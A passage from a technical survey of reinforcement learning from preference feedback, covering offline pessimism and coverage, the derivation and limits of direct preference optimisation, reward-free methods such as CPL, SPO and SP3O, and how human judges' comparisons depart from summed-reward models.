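Such a failure can happen in a variant of the running example with a third action, "new", which always leads to a state X worth 0. The dataset contains a huge number of comparisons between G, M and B, but only one of X with M. The judge prefers X in that comparison with probability 0.426. When this happens, the maximum-likelihood estimate of X's return is the largest value allowed, 1, and the learner chooses "new". It receives 0 instead of the 0.4 that "risky" is worth. The expected shortfall is therefore at least 0.426 · 0.4 ≈ 0.17, and more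 comparisons between G, M and B do not reduce it.

The pessimistic learner avoids this mistake. The judge's single answer has probability 0.668 if X is worth 1 and 0.426 if it is worth 0. The log-likelihoods differ by only 0.45, so with ζ = 2 the learner keeps both possibilities and does not choose "new".

The best-fitting reward in this example is accurate for nearly all the pairs in the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the estimate converges when error in each direction of feature space is weighted by how often the data test that direction. Maximising the estimate causes the trouble, because it favours actions whose rewards are overestimated. They connect this with an observation by Gao and colleagues that, as a policy is trained against a learned reward, its true reward can first rise and then fall. The developers of InstructGPT kept the trained policy close to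 the original one, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a practical form of pessimism.

For linear rewards, they bound the pessimistic learner's shortfall by a quantity of order

κ · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

Here x is the difference between the best policy's expected features and the reference features, and Σ is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the compared pairs. The last factor measures coverage and has the same form as the uncertainty u in Pacchiano and colleagues' online algorithm. The online learner looks for policies with high uncertainty, whereas the offline learner avoids them. If the coverage factor is at most C, no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order C√(d/n), so the bound is optimal apart from κ. The same approach works for whole trajectories if their features are sums over steps.

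Many offline datasets contain rankings instead of single comparisons. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into all its pairs and treated each pair as a separate comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that the resulting reward estimate converges, but that an estimate based on the probability of the full ranking is more precise when the dataset is large.

### When good coverage of single steps is not enough

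If returns add up over steps, we might expect C_step to be the right measure of coverage. Zhan and colleagues prove that it can be useless. In a simple version of their example, there is one state, two steps and two actions, "left" and "right". Half the runs in the data are "left, right" and the other half are "right, left". There are two possible rewards:

- "left" is worth 1 at each step and "right" is worth 0;
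- "right" is worth 1 at each step and "left" is worth 0.

Every run in the data has return 1 under both rewards, so each comparison is a fair coin flip and gives no information about which reward is the true one. The best policy is "left, left" under one reward and "right, right" under the other, with a return of 2 in each case. Any policy's shortfalls from the best return under the two rewards add up to 2, so every learner falls short by at least 1 under one of them. Yet C_step is 2, since each action occurs half the time at each step. C_traj is infinite because neither of the best runs occurs in the data. A learner that saw the reward at each step would identify the best policy after a single run.

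They also prove a lower bound of order √((C_traj − 1)/n) for large n, which nearly matches their upper bound when C_R is as large as √C_traj. But the proof uses a score that changes only if the agent takes one particular action at every step. With more than one step, no sum of step rewards can produce such a score, so the result does not show that C_traj must determine how much data learning requires when a trajectory's score is the sum of its step rewards.

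### How a Markov data policy helps

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, obtain a guarantee that depends on C_step alone. Their algorithm, OPAC, starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. In each round, it

1. chooses a step reward and a value function together, looking for a pair that fits the judge's answers, roughly satisfies the Bellman equations and makes the current policy's lead over the data small;
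2. shifts the policy's probabilities towards actions with higher estimated values.

The first step makes the algorithm pessimistic. After the last round, the algorithm outputs a mixture that picks one round's policy at random and follows it for a whole episode.

They first analyse a learner that receives one noisy number per run, whose expected value is the run's return. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about H⁴C_step/ε² runs are enough to come within ε of the best policy. Some problems require on the order of H⁴/ε² runs even when C_step is at most 2 and transitions are deterministic. For learners that see the reward at each step, they cite a lower bound of order H³/ε². They attribute the extra factor of H in the single-number case to compressing H rewards into one number.

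For comparisons, they replace the squared error in the reward fit with logistic regression. The shortfall is then of order

H²√(C_step/n),

multiplied by constants that depend on the judge, plus a smaller term. This assumes that the algorithm runs at least n rounds and that its function classes are exactly right. The class of rewards must contain the true one. The class of value functions must contain the value function of every policy considered, and applying one step of the Bellman equations to any function in the class, with any candidate reward, must give another function in the class.

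Ren and Xie treat the judge's constants as fixed, but these are likely to grow exponentially with H, as κ does. The matching lower bound applies to numerical labels, not comparisons.

The theorem is consistent with the example with "left" and "right" because its assumptions exclude those data. Ren and Xie assume that both runs in each pair come independently from the same Markov policy. In the example, the action at step 2 is always the opposite of the action at step 1. With only one state, a Markov policy's action at step 2 cannot depend on its action at step 1, so a Markov policy that takes each action half the time also produces "left, left" and "right, right". Comparing these two runs shows which action earns the reward.

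The proof relies on an inequality from earlier work. Assign any number e to each state, action and step, and add these numbers up over a run. If the data come from a Markov policy, then

(average total under the target policy)² ≤ H · C_step · (average squared total in the data).

Let e be the error of a candidate reward. A reward that gives nearly correct total returns in the data then also gives nearly the correct value for the target. In the example, if e is 1 for "left" and −1 for "right", e sums to 0 over every run in the data but to 2 over "left, left", so the inequality fails. If both runs and the reference come from one Markov policy, the same inequality implies that C_R² is at most H · C_step/2, so FREEHAND also avoids exponential dependence on coverage.

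The assumption can easily fail in practice. Suppose one person always goes left and then right, and another always goes right and then left. Each follows a Markov policy, but their pooled records are the uninformative dataset above. OPAC's output is also a mixture of policies, so trajectories drawn from it would not generally meet the assumption.

The theorem also requires a run's return to be the sum of its step rewards. Ren and Xie study a task without this property, in which a run scores 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the data are collected by choosing between two actions at random, and only one succeeds at each step, an average of one run in 2ᴴ scores 1. The other runs give almost no information about which steps failed. By their lower bound, a learner with H = 20 needs at least 262,144 runs in the worst case to bring the expected shortfall below 1/8, even though C_step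 is at most 2. Using comparisons instead of scores does not reduce this number, because a learner that sees the scores could simulate the judge's answers.

### Adding online queries

A learner that can run more episodes can start from the existing comparisons and then ask about what they leave unresolved. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives n offline comparisons, runs K online episodes and then outputs one policy. The learner is judged only on simple regret, which is how far the final policy falls short of the optimal one, so it can explore freely during the online episodes.

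Their model describes the judge's competence with two numbers. The first is β, which has its usual meaning. The second, λ, measures how well the judge knows the true reward weights w. The judge acts on a different vector, w′, which is normally distributed around w with standard deviation 1/λ in each entry. The judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

σ(β · w′·(φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂))).

Asking for more comparisons averages out the randomness controlled by β but not the error in w′, which is the same in every answer. In the running example with one feature for each of M, G and B, the judge's own weights rank "safe" above "risky" with probability 0.21 when λ = 10 and about one in 40,000 when λ = 50. When they do, even unlimited comparisons would point to the wrong action.

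The algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), uses the offline data to form probability distributions over the rewards and transitions. These distributions account for λ and β, so a less competent judge's answers have less influence. In each online episode, as in dueling posterior sampling, PSPL makes two random draws from the distributions and plans a policy for each. Finally, it outputs the best policy for the most probable rewards and transitions.

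Agnihotri and colleagues bound the simple regret by a quantity of order √(δ₂S²AH³/K), up to logarithmic factors, where δ₂ shrinks exponentially as n grows. There are reasons to doubt this bound. It goes to 0 as K grows even when λ is fixed, although more answers from the same judge cannot correct the error in w′. It also contains no measure of coverage. With a million offline comparisons of M with B and none involving G, δ₂ is practically 0, so the bound is close to 0 after one online episode, even though one more answer could not settle what G is worth. Agnihotri and colleagues say they use visit counts in place of coverage coefficients, but these counts do not appear in the final bound. The formula for the judge's error rate also seems to have a sign error, since it gives a lower error rate to a judge who knows less about the reward.

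The exact calculation is impractical, so the experiments use an approximation. For each draw, the learner keeps each offline comparison with probability 0.6 and each online one with probability 0.75, adds noise to its prior assumptions, and finds the parameters that fit best.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested this version on the river task and the underpowered car, with five runs per setting. Regret fell as n, β or λ increased, and more offline data helped even with a mediocre judge (β = 5). PSPL also had lower regret than dueling posterior sampling and LPbRL, but LPbRL received no offline data, which gave PSPL an advantage. PSPL requires values for λ and β, which a user would have to estimate in practice.

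They also applied PSPL to Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human comparisons between generated images. They treated the steps by which a model turns noise into an image as a trajectory. In the examples they show, PSPL produced images with higher estimated rewards than dueling posterior sampling did.

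## Can a policy be learned without first estimating a reward?

Most of the algorithms described so far estimate a reward from the judge's answers and then plan with it. For a language model, this means training a second large network to predict rewards and then running reinforcement learning against its predictions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, skips both steps and adjusts the language model's own probabilities until they account for the judge's answers. DPO relies on an identity that holds when transitions are certain, as they are when a language model writes text. In other processes, DPO can produce the wrong policy.

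### A language model's answer as an episode

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each answer as an episode. The prompt is the start state, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The next state is the prompt plus everything written so far. A special end token finishes the episode. Answers vary in length, but Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, point out that a finished answer can count as a state that the process never leaves, so H can still be fixed.

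A model can write many different answers to one prompt, but all of this randomness comes from the policy, because the current state and the chosen token determine the next state. The state also contains the full history, so a Markov policy can do anything a history-dependent one can.

The original derivation of DPO treated the whole answer as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues later rederived it token by token. Their argument is easiest to follow in a process whose transitions may be random, because this shows where determinism matters.

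### From returns to action probabilities

Take a trajectory τ and two policies, π and π_ref. In the ratio of its probabilities under them, the start and transition probabilities cancel, as noted earlier. The logarithm of the ratio therefore contains only action probabilities:

ℓ(τ) = Σ log(π(aₕ|sₕ)/π_ref(aₕ|sₕ)), summed over the steps h.

In the running example, a policy that takes "risky" with probability 0.731 instead of 0.5 makes "risky, then G" 1.46 times as likely. This ratio does not depend on the 0.4 chance of reaching G.

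DPO looks for a policy that earns a high return without moving far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model as it was before preference training. The best policy π\* maximises the expected value of R(τ) − η · ℓ(τ), where η > 0 sets the size of the penalty. (Papers on language models usually write β for η.) For this goal, Q is still the reward plus the average value of the next state, but the Bellman equation for V becomes

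Vₕ(s) = η log Σ π_ref(a|s) · exp(Qₕ(s,a)/η), summed over the actions a.

This equation replaces the maximum over actions with a softened version, which approaches the maximum as η shrinks. The best policy is

π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Qₕ(s,a) − Vₕ(s))/η).

Taking logarithms gives η log(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Qₕ(s,a) − Vₕ(s). Replacing Q by its own Bellman equation and solving for the reward gives

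rₕ(sₕ,aₕ) = Vₕ(sₕ) − Σ Pₕ(s′|sₕ,aₕ) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) + η log(π\*(aₕ|sₕ)/π_ref(aₕ|sₕ)).

Adding this up over the episode, with ℓ now calculated for π\*, yields

R(τ) = V₁(s₁) + η · ℓ(τ) + luck(τ),

where luck(τ) = Σ [Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − Σ Pₕ(s′|sₕ,aₕ) · Vₕ₊₁(s′)]. Each term of the luck is the value of the state that the agent reached minus the average value of the states it could have reached with the same action.

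Suppose the reference policy in the running example tosses a fair coin between "safe" and "risky", and η = 0.1. The best policy then takes "risky" with probability 0.731, and the identity divides the returns as follows:

| Trajectory | V₁ | η · ℓ | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, then M | 0.362 | −0.062 | 0 | 0.3 |
| risky, then G | 0.362 | 0.038 | 0.6 | 1 |
| risky, then B | 0.362 | 0.038 | −0.4 | 0 |

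When transitions are certain, the luck is always 0. Two answers to the same prompt also share V₁, so their difference in return is η times their difference in ℓ. With a logistic judge and β = 1,

Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(η · ℓ(τ₁) − η · ℓ(τ₂)).

DPO replaces π\* with the policy it is training and chooses the parameters that make the judge's answers most likely. This is the same regression as before, but the unknowns are now the policy's parameters. The learner needs no reward model and no new episodes.

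### What the implicit reward looks like

The quantity η log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) acts as a token-level reward. When transitions are deterministic, it equals r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) − Vₕ(s), which is the true reward after potential shaping with V as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every token-level reward is equivalent to one of this form, provided the two answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. DPO therefore loses no generality by representing rewards through a policy.

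Rafailov and colleagues examined these token rewards in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. Both errors stood out in the implicit reward, although the training data contained only judgments of whole summaries. They examined only a handful of hand-picked cases and call for a larger study.

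They also used the model's probabilities to search for better answers. Keeping the five most probable partial answers at each step raised the win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more than five made the answers much longer and lowered the win rate. Optimising an explicit reward too hard can have a similar effect.

The identity also explains why the probability of the preferred answers often falls during training, which had puzzled practitioners. The average of ℓ over answers drawn from the reference model is zero when the trained policy matches the reference and negative otherwise. If developers first train the reference model on the preferred answers, as is common, those answers lose probability on average.

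### When luck does not cancel

If a learner applies DPO in a process with random transitions, its model of the judge is wrong because it leaves out the luck. In the running example, "risky, then G" and "risky, then B" always have the same ℓ, so the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred, although a judge with β = 10 almost always prefers G. Only comparisons between a safe run and a risky one affect the fit, and for these the formula gives "risky" the same chance of winning whether it led to G or to B. The best fit sets that chance to the overall win rate of "risky", 0.428. A learner that knows β and uses η = 0.1 then takes "risky" with probability 0.43 instead of 0.73. As η shrinks, the learner moves towards always playing safe, while the correct policy moves towards always taking the risk.

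A learner that counts wins and ignores the trajectories makes this mistake. The mistake is again small when the judge is noisy. At β = 1, the learner takes "risky" with probability 0.71, which is nearly right.

If an agent could choose any distribution over trajectories, with the same penalty η for leaving the reference, it would reach G more than 99.99% of the time after "risky". DPO's formula describes this agent exactly, but no policy can raise that chance above 0.4.

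Rafailov and colleagues note that a key step in their proof fails in general decision processes. They extend the result to image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step, where the policy is random but the transitions are deterministic. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) states that the same derivation does not yield the DPO loss when transitions are random. Accounting for that randomness would require estimating the transition probabilities and the value function V, and the method was appealing because it avoided such estimates.

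Language models face random transitions when they use tools or talk to people. Xiong and colleagues study models that solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. They include the output in the state but leave its tokens out of ℓ, since the model did not generate them. This removes the transition probabilities but does not account for luck in the transitions. Ignoring that luck hardly matters for most code, because running the same code again gives the same output. It could matter much more for a model that searches the web or negotiates with someone.

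One study collected new answers from the model as it improved and judged them only by whether the final result was correct. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. A newer 9-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points on the same two sets. Other methods for agents have been used without a derivation. According to *SDPO* (2025), an earlier method called ETO added up the log ratios over whole sessions "without rigorous proof".

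### Contrastive Preference Learning

The luck term also disappears if the judge ignores luck. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the judge scores a segment by how good its decisions were, the regret-based model of judgment. The score is the sum of the advantages Qₕ(s,a) − Vₕ(s) under the best policy. By the identity above, this sum equals η · ℓ(τ), even when transitions are random.

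The resulting method, CPL, uses almost the same formula as DPO. It omits the reference policy, which is equivalent to using a uniform one, and it can discount later steps. In the running example at β = 10, a judge who scores decisions prefers "risky" to "safe" with probability 0.731, whatever state follows. From these preferences, CPL finds the correct policy. If the judge scores returns instead, CPL makes the same mistake as DPO.

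Hejna and colleagues prove that contrastive preference learning (CPL) recovers the best policy from unlimited comparisons if the judge follows the assumed model. With limited data, many policies can fit equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. To counter this, Hejna and colleagues give the losing segment less weight in the formula, so that raising the probabilities of both segments improves the fit. This keeps the policy closer to the actions in the data.

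Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning (CPL) on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 64-step segments from policies that succeeded about half the time. A program generated the comparisons using the estimated advantages of a fully trained policy. With 10,000 comparisons and direct access to the robot's state, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. From camera images, it performed about as well as P-IQL, which learns a reward first, but used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. The program's labels followed the preference model that CPL assumes, which favours CPL, although Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should help P-IQL too.

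### Self-play on win rates

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of a hidden reward and looks for a von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Wang and colleagues found such a policy by running two learning algorithms against each other. Swamy and colleagues show that one algorithm is enough, because two identical algorithms that start from the same policy will always choose the same policy, since the symmetry of the game gives them the same feedback in every round.

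In each round of their method, SPO, the learner

1. runs its current policy several times;
2. asks the judge to compare the resulting trajectories with each other;
3. gives each trajectory a reward equal to its win rate;
4. improves the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The average of the policies approaches a von Neumann winner. For A actions and episodes of H steps, its duality gap after T rounds is at most of order H√(log A/T). With the stated constant, this bound guarantees a gap of 0.1 after about a million rounds for five actions and ten steps. The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the exact win rates in each round.

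In the running example with β = 10, the learner starts by choosing between "risky" and "safe" with a fair coin. A run that ends in G wins 90% of its comparisons with this policy, one that ends in M wins 54%, and one that ends in B wins 17%. On average, "risky" therefore wins 46% of its comparisons and "safe" wins 54%, so the learner shifts towards "safe". Random transitions cause no error here, because "always safe" is the von Neumann winner, but a user who cares about the hidden return would still want "always risky".

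In practice, Swamy and colleagues' SPO algorithm compares each new trajectory with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones and divides the new trajectory's win rate equally among its steps. This division does not change which policy is best for a given reward. In tests with three options and circular preferences, SPO found the winner almost exactly, while a learner with a reward model settled on a single option. SPO also learned to collect reward early in an episode and hold back in the last quarter, which the learner with a reward model had difficulty learning. Both learners could query the judge throughout training.

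### Gradients from comparisons

Zhang and Ying keep the hidden return as the goal and allow random transitions. Their learner never estimates a reward for each step. It changes the policy's parameters by a small random amount, runs the old and new policies, and asks the judge M times to compare each pair of trajectories. The link function converts the answers into an estimated difference in return. Averaging these differences over pairs estimates the difference in value between the two policies, which the learner uses to adjust the parameters to increase the policy's value.

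In the running example, converting the answers first and then averaging gives the true advantage of "risky", whereas DPO effectively averages the answers first. Converting first requires an accurate estimate for each pair, which takes many answers where the link is flat. At β = 10, for instance, there is a 96% chance that 50 answers about G and M all agree.

For T updates with N random changes each, and a policy with d parameters, the error shrinks at the rate

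Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd^(3/2)/√N.

"Error" here means distance from a stationary point, where no small change improves the policy, so the learner may end at a local optimum. To keep the error fixed as d grows, T must grow as d, N as d³ and M as d⁴, ignoring logarithms. The total number of answers then grows as d⁸, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by 256. Although the bound is polynomial, it gives no practical assurance for a neural network. Zhang and Ying report that their algorithms nevertheless outperformed DPO and a standard reward-model method in simulations with random transitions.

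### SP3O

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) replaces the random changes with an ordinary gradient and asks the judge to compare two segments, which may start in different states, instead of complete runs. The judge scores a segment of L steps by its discounted reward plus an estimate of the reward that would follow if the current reference policy continued. This estimate can be wrong by up to ν.

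In each round, the learner runs the reference policy, cuts the runs into segments and asks about random pairs. It converts the answers about each pair into an estimated difference in score, D. To evaluate other policies on the same data, it multiplies D by the ratio of the two segments' probabilities under the new and old policies, which again depends only on action probabilities. The method limits how far each ratio can move from 1, because a few very large ratios would otherwise dominate the estimate.

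One theorem justifies using segments. If the reference policy equals the current policy, the gradient from segments is the gradient of the full problem multiplied by 1 − γᴸ, where γ is the discount factor. Using segments therefore changes only the step size, not the direction. The equality is exact only for the first update in each round, because that update moves the policy away from the reference.

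A second result concerns the length of the segments. If the judge views N steps in total, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ)/N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν.

Longer segments increase the first term because there are fewer of them, but reduce the second because they rely less on the judge's guess about the future. With γ = 0.99, N = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 and ν = 10, the bound is 10.2 for single steps, 3.8 for segments of about 285 steps and 6.1 for segments of 1,000 steps. This calculation treats the judge's scores as visible, so it leaves out the errors introduced by inferring them from one-bit answers.

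Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated walking and swimming robots. They compared it with an online version of DPO, with Zhang and Ying's method, and with P3O, an earlier method for one-step problems that SP3O generalises. They repeated each experiment 100 times, with 100 updates per method and 10 runs per update. For SP3O, they tried segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps. At the longest horizon, SP3O with at least one of these lengths had the highest average reward on every robot. On the swimming robot, SP3O improved as the horizon grew, while the other three methods got worse. In a separate test with 4,000 repetitions per setting, the best segment length increased with the number of steps the judge could view, as the bound predicts.

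The comparison is uneven. The judge saw the same number of steps under every method except Zhang and Ying's, but SP3O divided them into many more pairs, with 50 answers for each. At a horizon of 1,000, the 45 pairs of complete runs produce 2,250 answers per update, while segments of 20 steps produce 112,500. The simulated judge also based its estimate of the future on what happened later in the run, which a person watching a short clip could not see. The randomness in these standard simulations also comes mainly from the starting position, so they hardly test the random transitions that separate SP3O from DPO.

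The language experiment trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to give less toxic continuations of provocative prompts. SP3O compared single sentences, while the other methods compared whole continuations of up to 64 tokens. An automatic toxicity detector judged toxicity. Over five repetitions of 2,000 steps, SP3O achieved lower toxicity than online DPO for the same departure from the original model and performed about as well as P3O. Lengthening the continuations to 128 and 256 tokens made toxicity fall faster under SP3O and more slowly under the other methods. Comparing single sentences suits toxicity, which a reader can often recognise in one sentence, but it may miss flaws in a long argument that only show in the whole.

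### The case for keeping a reward model

A reward model lets the learner reuse old answers. With Wang and colleagues' interface, the number of questions does not depend on how many episodes the learner runs. SP3O needs new answers throughout training, or about 11 million over 100 updates in the robot example. Assmus and colleagues therefore limit SP3O to settings where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest that a learned preference model could supply some of the answers, but concede that it might bring back the problems of a reward model.

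An explicit reward also remains useful when the environment changes. If "risky" started leading to G only 20% of the time, a learner that knew the differences in reward between G, M and B could switch to "safe" without asking another question. A learner that had stored only a policy would need new comparisons. A learner can also use its uncertainty about the reward to choose questions, which raised success rates in Nabail and colleagues' 2026 robot experiments.

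Fitting one reward model to many answers averages out their errors. When Swamy and colleagues reversed some of the judge's answers at random, SPO matched the reward model on some control tasks and did noticeably worse on others. Results with human judges are also mixed. Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on four datasets with 100 or 500 human comparisons each. CPL scored 109 on one dataset, where two methods that learn a reward scored 89 and 87, but it scored 48 on another, where they scored 72 and 77. In these tests, CPL first needed a model that predicted people's preferences between segments, to make up for the small number of answers.

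For language models, the reward implicit in a policy may generalise poorly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one answer affects the implicit reward of another. The effect depends on a coefficient for each pair of tokens, one from each answer. If the model assigns both tokens a low probability and spreads its probability widely, the coefficient is close to 1 when the tokens are the same and close to 0 when they differ. Training on one answer may therefore do little to raise the implicit reward of another that makes the same point in different words.

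Longer episodes can also cause problems. In *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), an agent learned from episodes of 3 to 8 retrieval steps but then had to work for up to 20. DPO on whole trajectories could not extrapolate to the longer episodes, so the developers compared single steps instead. They also found that a nearly random reference policy makes DPO worse, because staying close to it serves no purpose.

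Removing the reward model simplifies learning and, according to *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), eliminates a major source of overfitting. But the paper adds that DPO tends towards mode collapse, in which the policy keeps producing a narrow range of answers. Rafailov and colleagues regard the choice between the two approaches as largely an empirical question.

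## What happens when people supply the comparisons?

Most of the guarantees so far assume a judge who compares total returns through a known link function. People may compare something else, contradict themselves, or make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Each departure undermines different guarantees.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano et al. asked people to compare clips one to two seconds long instead of whole trajectories. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues with less than ten times as much human time. The learner learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, and people needed a while to understand even a very short clip.

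Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to maximise the predicted reward.
2. People compared pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour.
3. A neural network learned to predict a reward for each step from all the answers so far.

The third process is the logistic regression described earlier, with a neural network in place of the weight vector. People could also declare a tie, which counted as half a preference for each clip, or say they could not compare the clips, which removed the pair from the data. Christiano et al. trained several networks on different samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, but on some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

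A logistic judge almost never errs when the difference in return is large, but a person can always press the wrong key. Christiano et al. therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time:

Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 0.9 · σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)) + 0.05.

The right-hand side is a valid link function, so the results for known links still apply. But large differences become harder to measure. At a difference of 5, the learner needs about ten times as many comparisons to reach the same standard error.

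Ignoring the random answers can be worse. In the running example with β = 10, a judge who sometimes answers at random prefers G to M with probability 0.949 and M to B with probability 0.907. A learner that assumes a purely logistic judge and compares only "safe" with "risky" places M 0.44 of the way from B to G. "Risky" is better only if M is less than 0.4 of the way, so this learner chooses "safe" no matter how many answers it collects.

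The experiments covered eight simulated robots, with 700 human answers each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. Answering took people between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. On the robot tasks, agents trained on these answers came close to agents trained on the true reward. On Atari, an agent trained on answers from a program that compared true rewards matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, but remained behind it throughout on Breakout and Space Invaders. Agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. Every result with human answers comes from a single run, and one of the paper's authors supplied the answers for two of the robots.

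People could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. One robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour. But people had to keep giving answers during training. When Christiano et al. collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies.

Later work kept the logistic model of comparisons but changed much of the rest. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that they assumed people always prefer a demonstration to the agent's own behaviour. PEBBLE (2021) lets the agent explore before requesting any comparisons, and reuses old experience by recalculating its rewards whenever the reward model changes. SURF adds artificial labels to pairs on which the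 reward model is already confident. Direct preference optimisation removed the separate reward network for language models.

*B-Pref* (2021) warns that the usual logistic model can infer preferences poorly when it doesn't account for a judge's irrationality or bias. The paper's simulated judges make random mistakes or give recent rewards more weight. Abdelkareem and colleagues report that both PEBBLE and the 2017 method did well in these tests only when the judge made no errors.

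### Do people add up rewards?

Christiano et al. told their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Under these instructions, the contractors should have compared only the rewards inside each clip. Even so, they favoured progress that had not yet earned a reward. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so it learns little from the true reward. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons outscored one trained on the true reward.

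Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose the model that contrastive preference learning assumes, in which people judge how far each action fell short of the best available one. With V and Q calculated for the best policy, the shortfall of a segment is

D(τ) = Σ [Vₕ(sₕ) − Qₕ(sₕ,aₕ)],

and the judge prefers τ₁ with probability σ(D(τ₂) − D(τ₁)). Knox and colleagues call D the segment's regret. It measures the decisions in one segment, whereas a learner's regret measures its losses over all K episodes.

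Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have return −2, so a person who compares returns is equally likely to prefer either. The first clip has no shortfall. Each step away adds 2 points to the shortfall, one for the step itself and one for undoing it, so the second clip has a shortfall of 4. At β = 1, a person who compares shortfalls prefers the first clip with probability 0.982.

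When transitions are deterministic, the shortfall equals the value of the first state minus the sum of the segment's return and the value of its last state. The judge therefore gives credit for ending in a good position. If both segments are complete episodes from the same start state, the two models agree. They differ when segments stop early or when chance affects the outcome. In the running example, "risky, then B" has no shortfall and "safe, then M" has a shortfall of 0.1, so a judge who compares shortfalls without error prefers the run with the worse outcome.

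### The human evidence

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two per step. Participants learned the rules by playing, with points presented as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Knox and colleagues removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

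They fitted the scale of each model and measured its average loss on held-out data, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer. A coin toss has a loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the shortfall model 0.57. The models therefore assigned typical probabilities of 0.54 and 0.57 to the answers people gave, so neither predicts individual answers well. "No preference" answers are part of the reason, since no model can have a loss below 0.69 on them.

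A second test compared pairs with the same difference in return. Among these pairs, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more (rank correlations of at least 0.3). This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a segment, at least in this task.

The shortfall model also helped when answers were scarce. Knox and colleagues divided the data into small training sets and learned a reward from each. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the shortfall model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, which produced a policy worse than random driving without them.

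The van's movements were deterministic, so no participant saw a good decision turn out badly, and the study therefore does not show that people ignore luck. A model in which the judge adds the value of the final state to the observed return would fit these data just as well, and that judge would still count ending in B against "risky". Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. Their model also assumes that the judge can recognise the best action, which is less likely when the judge has little expertise in the task.

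### What survives if people judge decisions?

Suppose people compare trajectories by their shortfalls, but the learner assumes they compare summed rewards. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that the learner then estimates Q − V, the advantage of each action under the best policy. In the running example, this advantage is 0 for "risky", −0.1 for "safe" and 0 for the only action in each later state.

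A learner that treats these advantages as rewards still finds the best policy. In every state, the best actions have advantage 0 and all others have negative advantages, so a policy earns the maximum total of 0 only by always taking a best action. Such a reward can also speed up learning, because the learner can tell immediately which action is right. This may partly explain why methods based on summed reward work well with human judges.

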